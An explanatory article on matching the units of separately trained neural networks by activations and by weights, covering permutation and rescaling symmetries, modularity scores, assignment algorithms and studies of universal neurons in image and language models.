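# Matching the neurons of independently trained networks and testing whether their modules recur

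## Why modules from two training runs cannot be compared directly

A neural network passes numbers through successive layers of simple units, with an adjustable weight on each connection between one layer and the next. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network does its task well. In a trained network, some groups of units may be much more closely related to each other than to the rest. Researchers call these groups modules. To test whether a module reflects the task or is an accident of one training run, they can train the same network again from different random weights and look for the module in the result. However, the numbering of units is arbitrary, so unit 17 in the first network usually doesn't correspond to unit 17 in the second. Researchers therefore have to match the units of the two networks before they can say that a module has recurred.

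One complete training of a network from its own random starting weights is a *run*. Inside the network, each unit takes the numbers arriving from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A very common choice, ReLU, leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. In the notation of Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, a paper on lining up the weights of separately trained networks, layer l computes

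zₗ₊₁ = σ(Wₗ zₗ + bₗ)

where zₗ holds the numbers coming in, the matrix Wₗ has one row of weights per unit, bₗ holds the biases, and σ applies the nonlinear function to each entry separately. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and it is their units that need matching. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, one channel of a layer plays the part of one unit.

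Defining modules precisely requires a measure of how strongly two neurons are related. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats the network as a graph in which each neuron is a node, and the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers has the absolute value of the weight connecting them. A *module* is then a set of nodes with heavy edges among themselves and light edges to everything else, and a *partition* assigns every node to exactly one module. Other researchers measure how similarly two neurons respond to the same inputs, which can give quite different modules. Either method produces a list that assigns each numbered neuron to a module, and the numbering prevents direct comparison of lists from two training runs.

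### Reordering the units

A network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLU units and two outputs is enough to show this. The left column of the table gives its weights, and the right column gives them after the two hidden units are swapped, along with all their parameters.

| | Original | Hidden units swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit h₁ | ReLU(4x₁ + x₂ − 1) | ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂ + 2) |
| Hidden unit h₂ | ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂ + 2) | ReLU(4x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
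| Output y₁ | 3h₁ − h₂ | −h₁ + 3h₂ |
| Output y₂ | h₁ + 2h₂ | 2h₁ + h₂ |
| Hidden values for x = (1, 2) | 5 and 7 | 7 and 5 |
| Outputs for x = (1, 2) | 8 and 19 | 8 and 19 |

Every weight matrix differs between the columns, yet the outputs agree for this and every other input. This is *permutation symmetry*, which means that reordering a layer's units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's function.

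The general rule uses a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in every row and every column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list of numbers by P reorders it, and multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ restores the old order. For a hidden layer of any width, the function stays the same under

Wₗ → P Wₗ,  bₗ → P bₗ,  Wₗ₊₁ → Wₗ₊₁ Pᵀ

so the rows of the incoming weights and the biases move, and the columns of the next layer's weights move with them. The proof that Ainsworth and colleagues give is short. Because σ treats each entry separately, it makes no difference whether the reordering happens before or after it, and the layer's output is simply P zₗ₊₁. The next layer then computes Wₗ₊₁ Pᵀ P zₗ₊₁, and PᵀP cancels. If neighbouring hidden layers both change order, the matrix between them picks up a permutation on each side and becomes Pₗ Wₗ Pₗ₋₁ᵀ. For convolutional layers, *Interfaces and Modules*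 (2026) writes the same rule once for each position in the filter. The channels move, while the positions stay where they are, since shuffling those would produce a different convolution.

A layer of 512 units can be ordered in 512! ways, about 10¹¹⁶⁶, and the counts for separate layers multiply. Ainsworth and colleagues put the number of equivalent orderings at 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a three-layer network of width 512 (cubing 512! gives closer to 10³⁴⁹⁹·⁶, but the difference doesn't affect the argument) and at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. For comparison, they put the number of atoms in the observable universe at 10⁸². If two runs learned the same 512 units in some layer, each in its own random order, on average only one unit would sit at the same position in both, and this average is the same for a layer of any width. Comparing the units by position would therefore miss almost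 all of the agreement.

In ordinary networks, the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, point out that the usual methods of drawing the starting weights treat all units of a layer alike, and so does gradient training. If the units are reordered at the start, training produces the same network with its units in the new order, so only the random seed determines the order. Some designs deliberately break this symmetry, for instance by freezing some weights at constants that differ from unit to unit, and a given role can then land on the same unit in every run. This doesn't always work, because Bürgin and colleagues show that units can stay interchangeable on the inputs the network actually receives even when the architecture formally distinguishes them. They also write that in independent runs a layer often learns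 essentially the same set of features, mainly in a different order. Matching relies on the hope that this is true, but the claim is about single units and leaves open whether the same units also group together in the same way.

### Scores and membership

It is easy to confuse how modular a network is with which units make up its modules.

A score answers the first. Filan and colleagues use the normalised cut, or n-cut. For each module, take the total weight of the edges that leave it and divide by the total edge weight attached to its nodes, with internal edges counted from both ends; then add up the results. Low values mean well-separated modules. In the small network above, the best division into two puts x₁, h₁ and y₁ in one module and x₂, h₂ and y₂ in the other. Edges of total weight 4 cross between them, the attached weights are 18 and 14, and the n-cut is 4/18 + 4/14, or about 0.51.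 The other common score is the modularity Q, for which Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, give the formula

Q = Σᵢ [eᵢ/m − (dᵢ/2m)²]

Here m is the total edge weight in the graph, eᵢ is the edge weight inside module i, and dᵢ is the edge weight attached to the module's nodes. The published formula counts edges, but with weighted edges the sums run over weights. The first term is the share of edge weight that falls inside the module, and the second is the share that random wiring would put there. The small network has Q = 7/16 − (18/32)² + 5/16 − (14/32)², about 0.24.

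Swapping the hidden units changes neither number, since the sums run over the same edges. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, notes that a modularity score built on a graph of neurons is also unchanged, because a permutation only relabels the nodes. Researchers can therefore compare the scores from two runs without matching neurons. *Brain network similarity*, a review of brain-network methods, similarly separates methods that need a known correspondence between nodes from those that don't, such as comparisons of whole-graph statistics.

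Module membership, by contrast, depends on how the hidden units are numbered. The hidden unit in the same module as x₁ and y₁ is unit 1 in the original network and unit 2 in the swapped network. Inputs and outputs keep their identity because the data fix what each of them represents. If the hidden units are compared by position, both appear to have changed modules, even though the two networks differ only in the order of those units.

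A third network has the original hidden units but exchanges the output formulas, so that y₁ = h₁ + 2h₂ and y₂ = 3h₁ − h₂. Its n-cut is again 0.51 and its Q is again 0.24. But its modules group x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁, and no reordering of the hidden units will put x₁ and y₁ in the same module. So the original network, a relabelled copy of it, and a network with a different organisation all have the same n-cut and Q. Matching the units distinguishes the relabelled copy from the network with a different organisation.

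The same thing happens at a more realistic size. Filan and colleagues trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with four hidden layers of 256 units, pruned 90% of the weights, and divided each network into four modules. The n-cut averaged 2.000, with a standard deviation of 0.035. (Dividing by the number of modules gives 0.5, which means that an edge picked by weight from a randomly chosen module leads out of the module half the time.) With dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, the average fell to 1.840, and finding this did not require matching modules between networks. But the narrow spread among the ten runs does not show that the same four modules formed each time. Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer, 320 times per network, and the shuffled networks averaged 2.042. For three of the ten networks, at least one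 shuffled version had an n-cut as low as the trained network's or lower. A network and a random shuffle of its weights can evidently have the same score, and there is no reason to expect their modules to correspond.

Even a single network can have many different partitions with nearly the same modularity score, Q. Good and colleagues calculate that in a graph of 20 equal, sparsely connected modules, wrongly merging two of them lowers Q by at most 0.005, and that there are at least 2¹⁹ (over half a million) ways of combining the modules into competing partitions. They also show that the highest attainable Q depends strongly on the graph's size and number of modules. It is therefore safest to compare scores between runs with the same architecture, degree of pruning and number of modules.

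### Rescaling and sign flips

Other changes besides permutation also leave a network's function unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor c multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the effect. In networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric about zero, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights changes nothing downstream. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues these changes and several others. With batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's input over a batch of examples, the incoming weights can be rescaled without any compensating change. Attention layers in transformers permit a much larger family of changes.

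Sign flips don't change a graph built from absolute weights, but rescaling does. For example, a network with one input, one ReLU unit and one output, with an incoming weight of 3, an outgoing weight of 2 and no biases, computes 6x for positive x. Halving the first weight and doubling the second leaves the function unchanged, since 1.5 times 4 is also 6. But if the graph has to split into two modules, the lowest n-cut groups the unit with the input in the first version (1.25, against 1.43 for the runner-up) and with the output in the second (1.16, against 1.57). The lowest score also changes, so rescaling affects scores even though reordering the neurons does not. Three nodes are an extreme case, but every unit in a wide ReLU layer can be rescaled in this way.

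The same freedom affects other ways of describing units. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on pruning, shows that when ReLU units are ranked by the variance of their activations, rescaling can produce any order, provided the variances are not zero. Ranking them by variance multiplied by the squared length of their outgoing weights gives an order that rescaling does not change. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, states the general principle that a statistic read as a property of the model's function must keep its value under every function-preserving change the architecture allows. The paper tests this on a count of significant directions in the activations of language models, using rotations of the coordinates. In the arm of the experiment that isolated the cause, the count changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases. This bears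 on partitions into modules only by analogy, but it suggests how large such an artefact can get.

The remedy is to fix the scale of every unit before building the graph. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) start at the first hidden layer and work upward, dividing each unit's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same length. Every hidden unit's incoming weight vector then has length 1, and the network still computes the same function. Filan and colleagues use a length of √2 and include the bias when calculating it. They adopted this step for experiments that trained networks to have a low n-cut, because training would otherwise have lowered the n-cut by rescaling units without making the network "more modular in any real sense".

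Normalising makes rescaled copies agree, but it does not reveal which partition was the true one. At length 1, both versions of the three-node network become (1, 6), and the unit joins the output. At length 3, both would become (3, 2), and the unit would join the input. The constant is a choice, as Pittorino and colleagues acknowledge about theirs, but a comparison needs both runs to be normalised in the same way.

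Even when the length of each unit's weights is fixed, the weights can still vary without changing what the network computes on a given set of inputs. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) describe changes of this kind, which preserve the function only on those inputs, in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. For example, if two ReLU units switch on for exactly the same examples, their weights can be mixed without changing any output for those examples. For this reason, they regard raw weights and activations as an obscured view of the computation and argue for descriptions of a network that do not depend on which of the equivalent weights it has. A partition built from normalised weights therefore still depends partly on which of these weights a run happened to reach.

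### The order of the test

The test first puts both runs into the same normalised form and matches their units layer by layer. The match must then be checked, because an assignment algorithm returns a one-to-one pairing even for two networks with nothing in common. Next, the test finds modules in each run separately, uses the matching to translate one run's partition into the other's numbering, and compares the two partitions with an index of agreement. Finally, it repeats the whole measurement on a null comparison, where no real correspondence exists, to find out how much agreement would arise by chance.

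## Matching units by their responses to the same inputs

Activation matching pairs the units of two networks by how similarly they respond to the same inputs. A researcher feeds one set of images or sentences through both networks and records every unit's outputs. If a unit in each network responds to vertical edges, the two units' records will look alike, wherever the units sit in the layer. Comparing the records gives a score for every possible pair, and an algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score.

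For one hidden layer, let Z_A be the table of activations in run A, with one row per unit and one column per input, and let Z_B be the same table for run B. Multiplying Z_B by a permutation matrix P reorders its rows, and the best matching is the P that minimises

‖Z_A − P Z_B‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. Expanding the square gives ‖Z_A‖² + ‖P Z_B‖² − 2⟨Z_A, P Z_B⟩, where the angle brackets mean multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up the products. The first term doesn't contain P, and the second has the same value for every P, because reordering rows leaves the sum of their squares alone. So minimising the distance is the same as maximising the last product, which is also equal to

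⟨P, Z_A Z_Bᵀ⟩

Entry (i, j) of Z_A Z_Bᵀ is the inner product of unit i's record in run A and unit j's record in run B. This is the pair's score, and P selects one score from each row and each column. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, call the minimum of ‖Z_A − P Z_B‖ over all choices of P the one-to-one matching distance. Subtracting each record's mean and then scaling the record to length 1 makes the scores Pearson correlations.

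### Choosing the pairs

The linear assignment problem is to choose one entry from each row and column of a table so that their total is as large as possible. The correlations below, for a layer of three units, show why choosing them takes some care.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| a₂ | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| a₃ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Taking the largest entry first pairs a₁ with b₁ (0.9). The largest entry still available then pairs a₃ with b₃ (0.6), which leaves a₂ with b₂ (0.3), for a total of 1.8. The best matching pairs a₁ with b₂ (0.8), a₂ with b₁ (0.85) and a₃ with b₃ (0.6), for a total of 2.25. If units in run A may share a partner, using the largest entry in each row raises the total to 2.35, but b₁ then has two partners and b₂ has none.

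Three units allow only six matchings, but a layer of N units allows N!, far too many to try. Khosla and Williams explain why the problem is still easy. If P may contain fractions, with every row and column still summing to 1, the problem resembles shipping goods from N warehouses to N customers at the lowest cost, where a warehouse may split its stock. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, the corners of the set of allowed shipping plans are exactly the permutation matrices. A linear cost reaches its minimum at some corner, so splitting stock never lowers the cost, and linear programming finds the best matching exactly. Specialised methods such as the Hungarian algorithm are faster. Their running time grows roughly as the cube of the layer's width, and they can handle layers of several thousand units.

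The researcher repeats this for each hidden layer. They can match the layers in any order, because they can record and compare a layer's activations without knowing how the units below it correspond.

### What counts as a similar response

Without the scaling to length 1, the table holds covariances, and units with large activations dominate the total. For example, if the activations of a₁ and b₁ vary ten times as widely as those of the other units, their covariance is 90, the next largest entry is 8.5, and the best matching now pairs a₁ with b₁.

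Differences of this size are common. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different random weights and found that the most active units in a layer had average activations ten to a hundred times those of the least active. A unit that responded to horizontal lines averaged 121.8 in one run, while similar units in two other runs averaged about 27. Such differences needn't mean anything, since rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change the network's function. Li and colleagues therefore matched units by correlation, which ignores scale. As a check, they repeated the matching with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

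The sign of a correlation matters for ReLU units, where −0.9 means that one unit tends to be on when the other is off. In a tanh network the sign is arbitrary, so the table should hold absolute values. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) matches the dimensions of separately trained models with the Hungarian algorithm, allowing sign flips.

A correlation also describes only the inputs used to compute it. On a set of images without any wheels, a unit that responds to faces looks the same as a unit that responds to both faces and wheels. The set has to cover what the network was built to handle, and it has to be large, because the best of many correlations can be high by chance. If two networks had nothing in common, and one unit were compared with 98,304 candidates on 100 independent inputs, the best correlation would be about 0.4. With 10,000 inputs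 it would be about 0.04. These figures assume roughly bell-shaped distributions of activations, and units that fire rarely need more inputs. Neighbouring words in a text and neighbouring positions in an image are far from independent, so a million of them can provide much less information than a million independent inputs.

One protection is to choose the partners on one set of inputs and measure their correlations on another, as *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) does. A pair that matched by luck will usually lose most of its correlation on the second set.

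Researchers must also decide whether to record a unit before or after its nonlinearity. Two ReLU units whose incoming sums on four inputs are (−6, −1, 1, 2) and (−1, −6, 1, 2) have a correlation of 0.34 before the ReLU. After it, both units output (0, 0, 1, 2), and their correlation is 1. The next layer receives only the values after the ReLU, so these are the natural choice for comparing what units contribute to the computation. An advantage of recording before the nonlinearity is that the values still vary for a unit that is almost always off.

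A unit that outputs zero for every input has an undefined correlation with every other unit, because the formula divides by its standard deviation, which is zero. Entering zeros in its row of the table lets the algorithm run, but silent units are then paired arbitrarily, and including them in a later comparison of modules adds noise. Removing them and reporting how many there were is cleaner, but the two runs may have different numbers of silent units, which would leave the layers with different sizes.

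### Units without a counterpart

Linear assignment gives every unit a partner, even units with no real counterpart. Those units end up paired with one another at low correlations, so a module label carried across such a pair means very little.

Semi-matching lets units share partners, which avoids the worst pairs, but its score depends on the direction of the comparison. In the table above, the total is 2.35 when each unit of run A is paired with its best match in run B, and 2.30 in the other direction. Khosla and Williams object, more seriously, that semi-matching makes wide layers look similar to everything. In their example, layers X and Y have three units each and are completely uncorrelated, while layer Z has six units, three like those of X and three like those of Y. The semi-matching score is 0 between X and Y, but a perfect 1 between X and Z and between Y and Z.

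A stricter rule, called mutual nearest neighbours, keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) use it in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. In the table, this rule pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₃ with b₃, and leaves a₂ and b₂ unmatched. The best one-to-one matching paired a₁ with b₂ instead, so the choice of rule can change a unit's partner as well as whether it has one.

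For layers of different widths, Khosla and Williams propose *soft matching*, which allows partial pairs. Each of the Nₓ units in the first layer holds an amount 1/Nₓ of some material, and each of the Nᵧ units in the second must receive 1/Nᵧ. If Pᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from unit i to unit j, and xᵢ and yⱼ are the two units' activation records, the best plan minimises

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²

This is a case of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. If the records are standardised, the same plan also maximises the average correlation weighted by P. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that other costs, such as correlation distance, also work. The resulting score is the same in both directions. In the example with X, Y and Z, it puts Z at 0.5 from each of the smaller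 layers.

Suppose the researcher removes b₂ from the table because it is silent. Each of the three units in run A then holds 1/3, and each of the two remaining units in run B must receive 1/2. The best plan sends all of a₁ and half of a₂ to b₁, and the other half of a₂ and all of a₃ to b₃, for a score of 0.675. Because soft matching can't leave any part of a unit unmatched, half of a₂ goes to a unit with which it has a correlation of only 0.2.

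*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) solves for the soft-matching plan with network simplex, a standard linear-programming method, and points out that the plan is an ordinary permutation when the two layers have the same width. Corresponding layers in two complete runs of one architecture always have equal widths, so soft matching helps only after pruning or removing silent units. To compare modules, a reasonable procedure is to compute the best one-to-one matching, record each pair's correlation, and set aside the pairs whose correlation is no higher than that of pairs found after shuffling one run's inputs.

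### How well the units of image networks match

Li and colleagues published the first detailed one-to-one comparison. They trained four networks based on AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. The original AlexNet had split some layers into two halves with no connections between them, and Li and colleagues removed the split so that any grouping of units would come from training. They recorded each unit's activations on the whole ImageNet validation set and looked for partners in the same layer of another network. For the first two networks, the share of units with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 was as follows.

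| Convolutional layer | Units | No partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. For most units, especially the well-matched ones, semi-matching and one-to-one matching gave the same partner. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner often had a much lower correlation.

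Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may cover the same subspace, meaning the same set of combined responses, with different numbers of units. For example, one network might represent human faces with six units and another with five. A one-to-one matching can then pair five of the six with similar units, but it pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated one, even though the second network has learned about faces just as well.

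To test this idea, they predicted each unit in one run from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In conv1 an average of 4.7 units was enough for a fairly good prediction, and in conv2 an average of 2.5. So in these layers many units without a close partner do correspond to a small group. But in conv3 to conv5 the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not fully explain why. Their explanation therefore has support in the two layers where one-to-one matching already worked best, and remains open where it failed most. (They also found clusters of units spanning both networks, which bear more directly on modules.)

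Two runs could share a subspace without sharing any individual units, since the units of one might be arbitrary mixtures of the units of the other. Khosla and Williams tested for this with ResNet20, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 images from different random initial weights. They matched the units of two runs, then rotated the activations of one run in steps and matched again after each step. A rotation replaces the units with mixtures of them but keeps all the information in the layer. If the individual units were arbitrary, rotation wouldn't change the average correlation between matched units, but the correlation fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. The same happened between ResNet20 and a different architecture, VGG16, and between networks trained on different image sets. So some of the agreement is between individual units, though the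 test doesn't show how many of them have a usable match.

Newer evidence from vision networks is consistent with this. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a theoretical paper on why networks trained on hard tasks become similar, cites large comparisons in which both one-to-one and soft matching scored meaningfully above chance. The layers also matched in order, early with early and late with late, which gives some support to a procedure that compares only units in the same layer.

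### Universal neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) asked how many units recur across five training runs of the language model GPT-2 at each of two sizes. They looked at the hidden units of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token (a word or a piece of one) separately. For every unit in one run, they computed its correlation with every unit in each of the four other runs over 100 million tokens of text, and kept the highest.

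A high maximum isn't impressive by itself, given so many candidates. As a baseline, they multiplied the activations of each layer in the other run by a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation, and searched again among the mixtures. The *excess correlation* of unit i is

ϱᵢ = average over the other runs of (max ρᵢⱼ − max ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

where ρᵢⱼ is its correlation with an actual unit j and ρ̄ᵢⱼ its correlation with a rotated one. The maximum runs over all j in the other network, whatever their layer. Gurnee and colleagues call a unit universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge has no principled basis.

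In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 units passed (about 1.3%), and in GPT2-small 4.16% did. The tests differ from those used on AlexNet, so these shares are not directly comparable with the much higher ones for its early layers. A unit with a baseline of 0.2 needs a correlation of 0.7 to count as universal, while Li and colleagues required 0.5. But the rule lets units share partners, so a one-to-one matching could not pass more units at the same threshold.

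A unit with a close partner in one run usually had close partners in all of them, and the partners tended to lie at similar depths. Many of the universal units had a clear interpretation, such as responding to a single letter or to text about medicine, and many had near-duplicates within the same network. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 units that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. Duplicates create the same difficulty as the six face units and five face units, because if the number of copies varies between runs, a one-to-one matching has to pair some of them with unrelated units.

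*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five runs of GPT2-small through training, using 5 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of universal units at three thresholds for the excess correlation.

| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

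Most of the universal units were in place a quarter of the way through training, and over 80% of those found at one checkpoint still qualified at the next. After that point, the choice of threshold matters far more than further training. The 5.71% is not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of runs separately, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged over four. Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal units changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others had little effect. That would be remarkable, since the others make up about 94% of the units, and the result would need replication before anyone dismissed them as unimportant.

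The difference between GPT2-small and GPT2-medium suggests that larger models share a smaller fraction of their units. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that the baseline could produce this difference. Suppose a unit's best correlation is 0.75 in both models. It counts as universal if the baseline is 0.22 but not if the baseline is 0.28. If the highest correlation with a rotated unit grows faster with model size than the highest correlation with an actual one, the share of universal units will fall even though the match between runs is just as good. They raise this as a possibility but don't measure it, and they recommend a baseline that stays fixed across model sizes.

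It may not explain the whole gap. GPT2-small has 36,864 of these units and GPT2-medium has 98,304. If rotated units behaved like independent random draws, that increase would raise their expected maximum by only about 5%, although differences in layer structure could add to this. Pythia-160M, another small language model, provides stronger evidence. It has the same number of units as GPT2-small, yet only 1.26% of them were universal. Gurnee and colleagues describe its distributions of best, baseline and excess correlations as almost identical to those of GPT2-medium, which is more than twice as large. GPT2-small looks like the exception, and model size alone doesn't explain why, whether or not it affects the baseline.

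Dravid and colleagues provide better evidence on the effect of model size, using a mutual-nearest-neighbour rule that subtracts no baseline. They compared language models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5), with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. The number of matched units grew as a power of the total number of units, with an exponent between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. At these exponents, a model with 50 times as many units would have 7 to 15 times as many matches, so the share of its units that matched would be only 14% to 31% of the smaller model's share. Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters followed the same pattern.

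Two null comparisons support the result. Untrained networks gave few matches, and the number showed no trend with model size. Shuffling the inputs of one trained model, so that the two models' records no longer corresponded to the same text, cut the count to between about 20 and 100 at every model size. Relaxing the rule to accept any of the several closest candidates produced more matches but a similar exponent.

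Dravid and colleagues explain the shrinking share by competition for units. In their model, the r-th most useful pattern in the data, called the feature of rank r, has importance proportional to r^−β, with β above 1. A network has a limited capacity, proportional to its number of units N, for representing features cleanly in single units. It uses this capacity best by isolating the most important features and leaving the rest mixed together. Units dominated by one important feature should recur in other networks, while the mixtures can differ each time. The number of isolated features then grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than N, and the measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The model reproduces the trend, but it assumes that all the networks have the same ranking of features, and nobody has yet derived it from the training process.

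These comparisons are between model families, which differ in training data, architecture and how they divide text into tokens. Because the tokens differ, Dravid and colleagues averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models shared. Gurnee and colleagues used small models because training several large ones from different random weights is expensive. Comparing families avoids that expense, but two runs of one large model would differ in far fewer ways, so they may well share more units than these counts suggest.

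## Matching units by their weights, for two runs and for several

Weight matching pairs units by their connections instead of their responses. It requires only the two sets of trained weights, not images or text, and searches for the reordering of run B's units that brings run B's weights closest to run A's. Ainsworth and colleagues start from the first layer, where two units with nearly the same incoming weights and biases compute nearly the same thing and so should be paired.

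This comparison is harder in deeper layers because a unit's incoming weights are listed in the order of the units in the layer below. Suppose a second-layer unit has incoming weights (5, 0) in run A and another has (0, 5) in run B. If run B has the same two first-layer units in the opposite order, the weights are identical once those units are matched. Outgoing weights depend on the order of the layer above in the same way. The right match for a unit therefore depends on how the units in the adjacent layers are matched, which is not the case when matching by activations.

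### The objective and why it is hard

Let Aₗ and Bₗ be the weight matrices of layer l in the two runs, and let Pₗ be the permutation applied to hidden layer l of run B. As with activations, minimising the squared distance between the two networks means maximising an inner product. For two hidden layers, it is

⟨A₁, P₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₂, P₂B₂P₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨A₃, B₃P₂ᵀ⟩

The inputs and outputs have a fixed order, so the first and last terms contain one permutation each. The middle term contains two, and every further hidden layer adds another term with two. Each layer's biases also add a term, the inner product of run A's biases with run B's reordered ones.

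Some architectures restrict the permutations. In a residual network, layers whose outputs are added together must share a permutation. Group normalisation groups units by position, so Ainsworth and colleagues expect permutation methods to fail on networks that use it, though they haven't tested this. Transformers need further rules for attention heads and experts.

With one hidden layer, the objective is ⟨P₁, A₁B₁ᵀ + A₂ᵀB₂⟩. This is an ordinary linear assignment problem, and the standard algorithms solve it exactly. Beyond one hidden layer, Ainsworth and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard and that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a score within any constant factor of the best. (Both statements rest on the usual assumption that P and NP differ.)

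The proof uses the quadratic assignment problem, a classic hard problem in which a single permutation reorders both the rows and the columns of a table. The middle term has separate permutations for rows and columns, but adding a large multiple of the identity matrix to one table and subtracting it from the other makes any solution with two different permutations score worse than every solution that uses the same one twice. A fast method for the middle term would therefore also solve the quadratic assignment problem. The written proof ends with a slightly weaker claim than the lemma, that no polynomial-time scheme can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may well be easier, but it does mean that a weight matching comes without proof that it is the best one.

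### Matching one layer at a time

If every permutation except Pₗ is held fixed, only two terms contain Pₗ, and both are linear in it. The best Pₗ is then the solution of a linear assignment problem with the score table

Sₗ = Aₗ Pₗ₋₁ Bₗᵀ + Aₗ₊₁ᵀ Pₗ₊₁ Bₗ₊₁

Entry (i, j) adds up two similarities. The first compares the incoming weights of unit i in run A and unit j in run B, with the layer below in its current matched order. The second does the same for their outgoing weights and the layer above. Ainsworth and colleagues build their algorithm on this table:

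1. Set every permutation to the identity, which leaves run B in its original order.
2. Visit the hidden layers in random order. At each one, compute Sₗ from the current permutations of the neighbouring layers and replace Pₗ with the best assignment.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass over the layers changes nothing.

The algorithm always stops. Each change raises the total score, so it can never return to an earlier set of permutations, and there are only finitely many sets. (An implementation should leave Pₗ alone when the new assignment merely ties with the old one, or it could switch back and forth forever.)

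On one V100 graphics card, matching took 3 seconds for a fully connected network with three layers of 512 units, 33 seconds for ResNet50, and 194 seconds for a ResNet20 widened 32 times. In a few tests where run B was a shuffled copy of run A, the algorithm recovered the shuffle exactly in three or four passes. This check is worth repeating for any new implementation, but it is easy to pass because every unit has an exact match.

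Repeated passes over the layers matter a great deal. Ainsworth and colleagues matched two ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, averaged their weights, and measured the accuracy of the averaged network. It was 51% when they ran the algorithm to convergence, but only about 7% after a single pass. An earlier method, which goes through the layers once and uses only each layer's incoming weights, reached 1.38%.

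They also give a small example where such a one-way pass fails. Two networks have two hidden layers of two units each, and ε is a tiny positive number. In both, the first layer's weights are 1 and 1 + ε, so the two units are almost interchangeable. Run A uses the first unit of each layer to produce its output, while run B uses the second. A one-way pass compares only incoming weights, which barely distinguish the first-layer units even though the two runs use them differently further up. It keeps the original order in the first layer because that order scores better by just ε², and no later step can correct this. The layer-by-layer algorithm also compares outgoing weights, so it swaps the second layer and then returns to swap the first.

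### A matching that gets stuck

The algorithm can still stop too early, because it changes one layer at a time. For example, two networks might each have one input, two hidden layers of two units, and one output. In both, the first layer has weights (1, 0)ᵀ and the second layer's matrix is the identity. The output weights are (1, 0) in run A and (0, 1.5) in run B. There are four possible matchings.

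| First layer | Second layer | First term | Middle term | Last term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | keep | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| swap | keep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| keep | swap | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| swap | swap | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The original order scores 3, and swapping either layer alone lowers the score. The algorithm therefore stops immediately, even though swapping both layers would raise the score to 3.5.

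Starting from random permutations helps, but visiting the layers in a different order doesn't, since neither first step is an improvement. If all four starting points are equally likely and the layer order is random, half of the attempts end at 3.5, and the chance that five attempts all miss it is about 3%. To randomize the starting point, the researcher can shuffle run B's units before each attempt and undo the shuffle afterwards.

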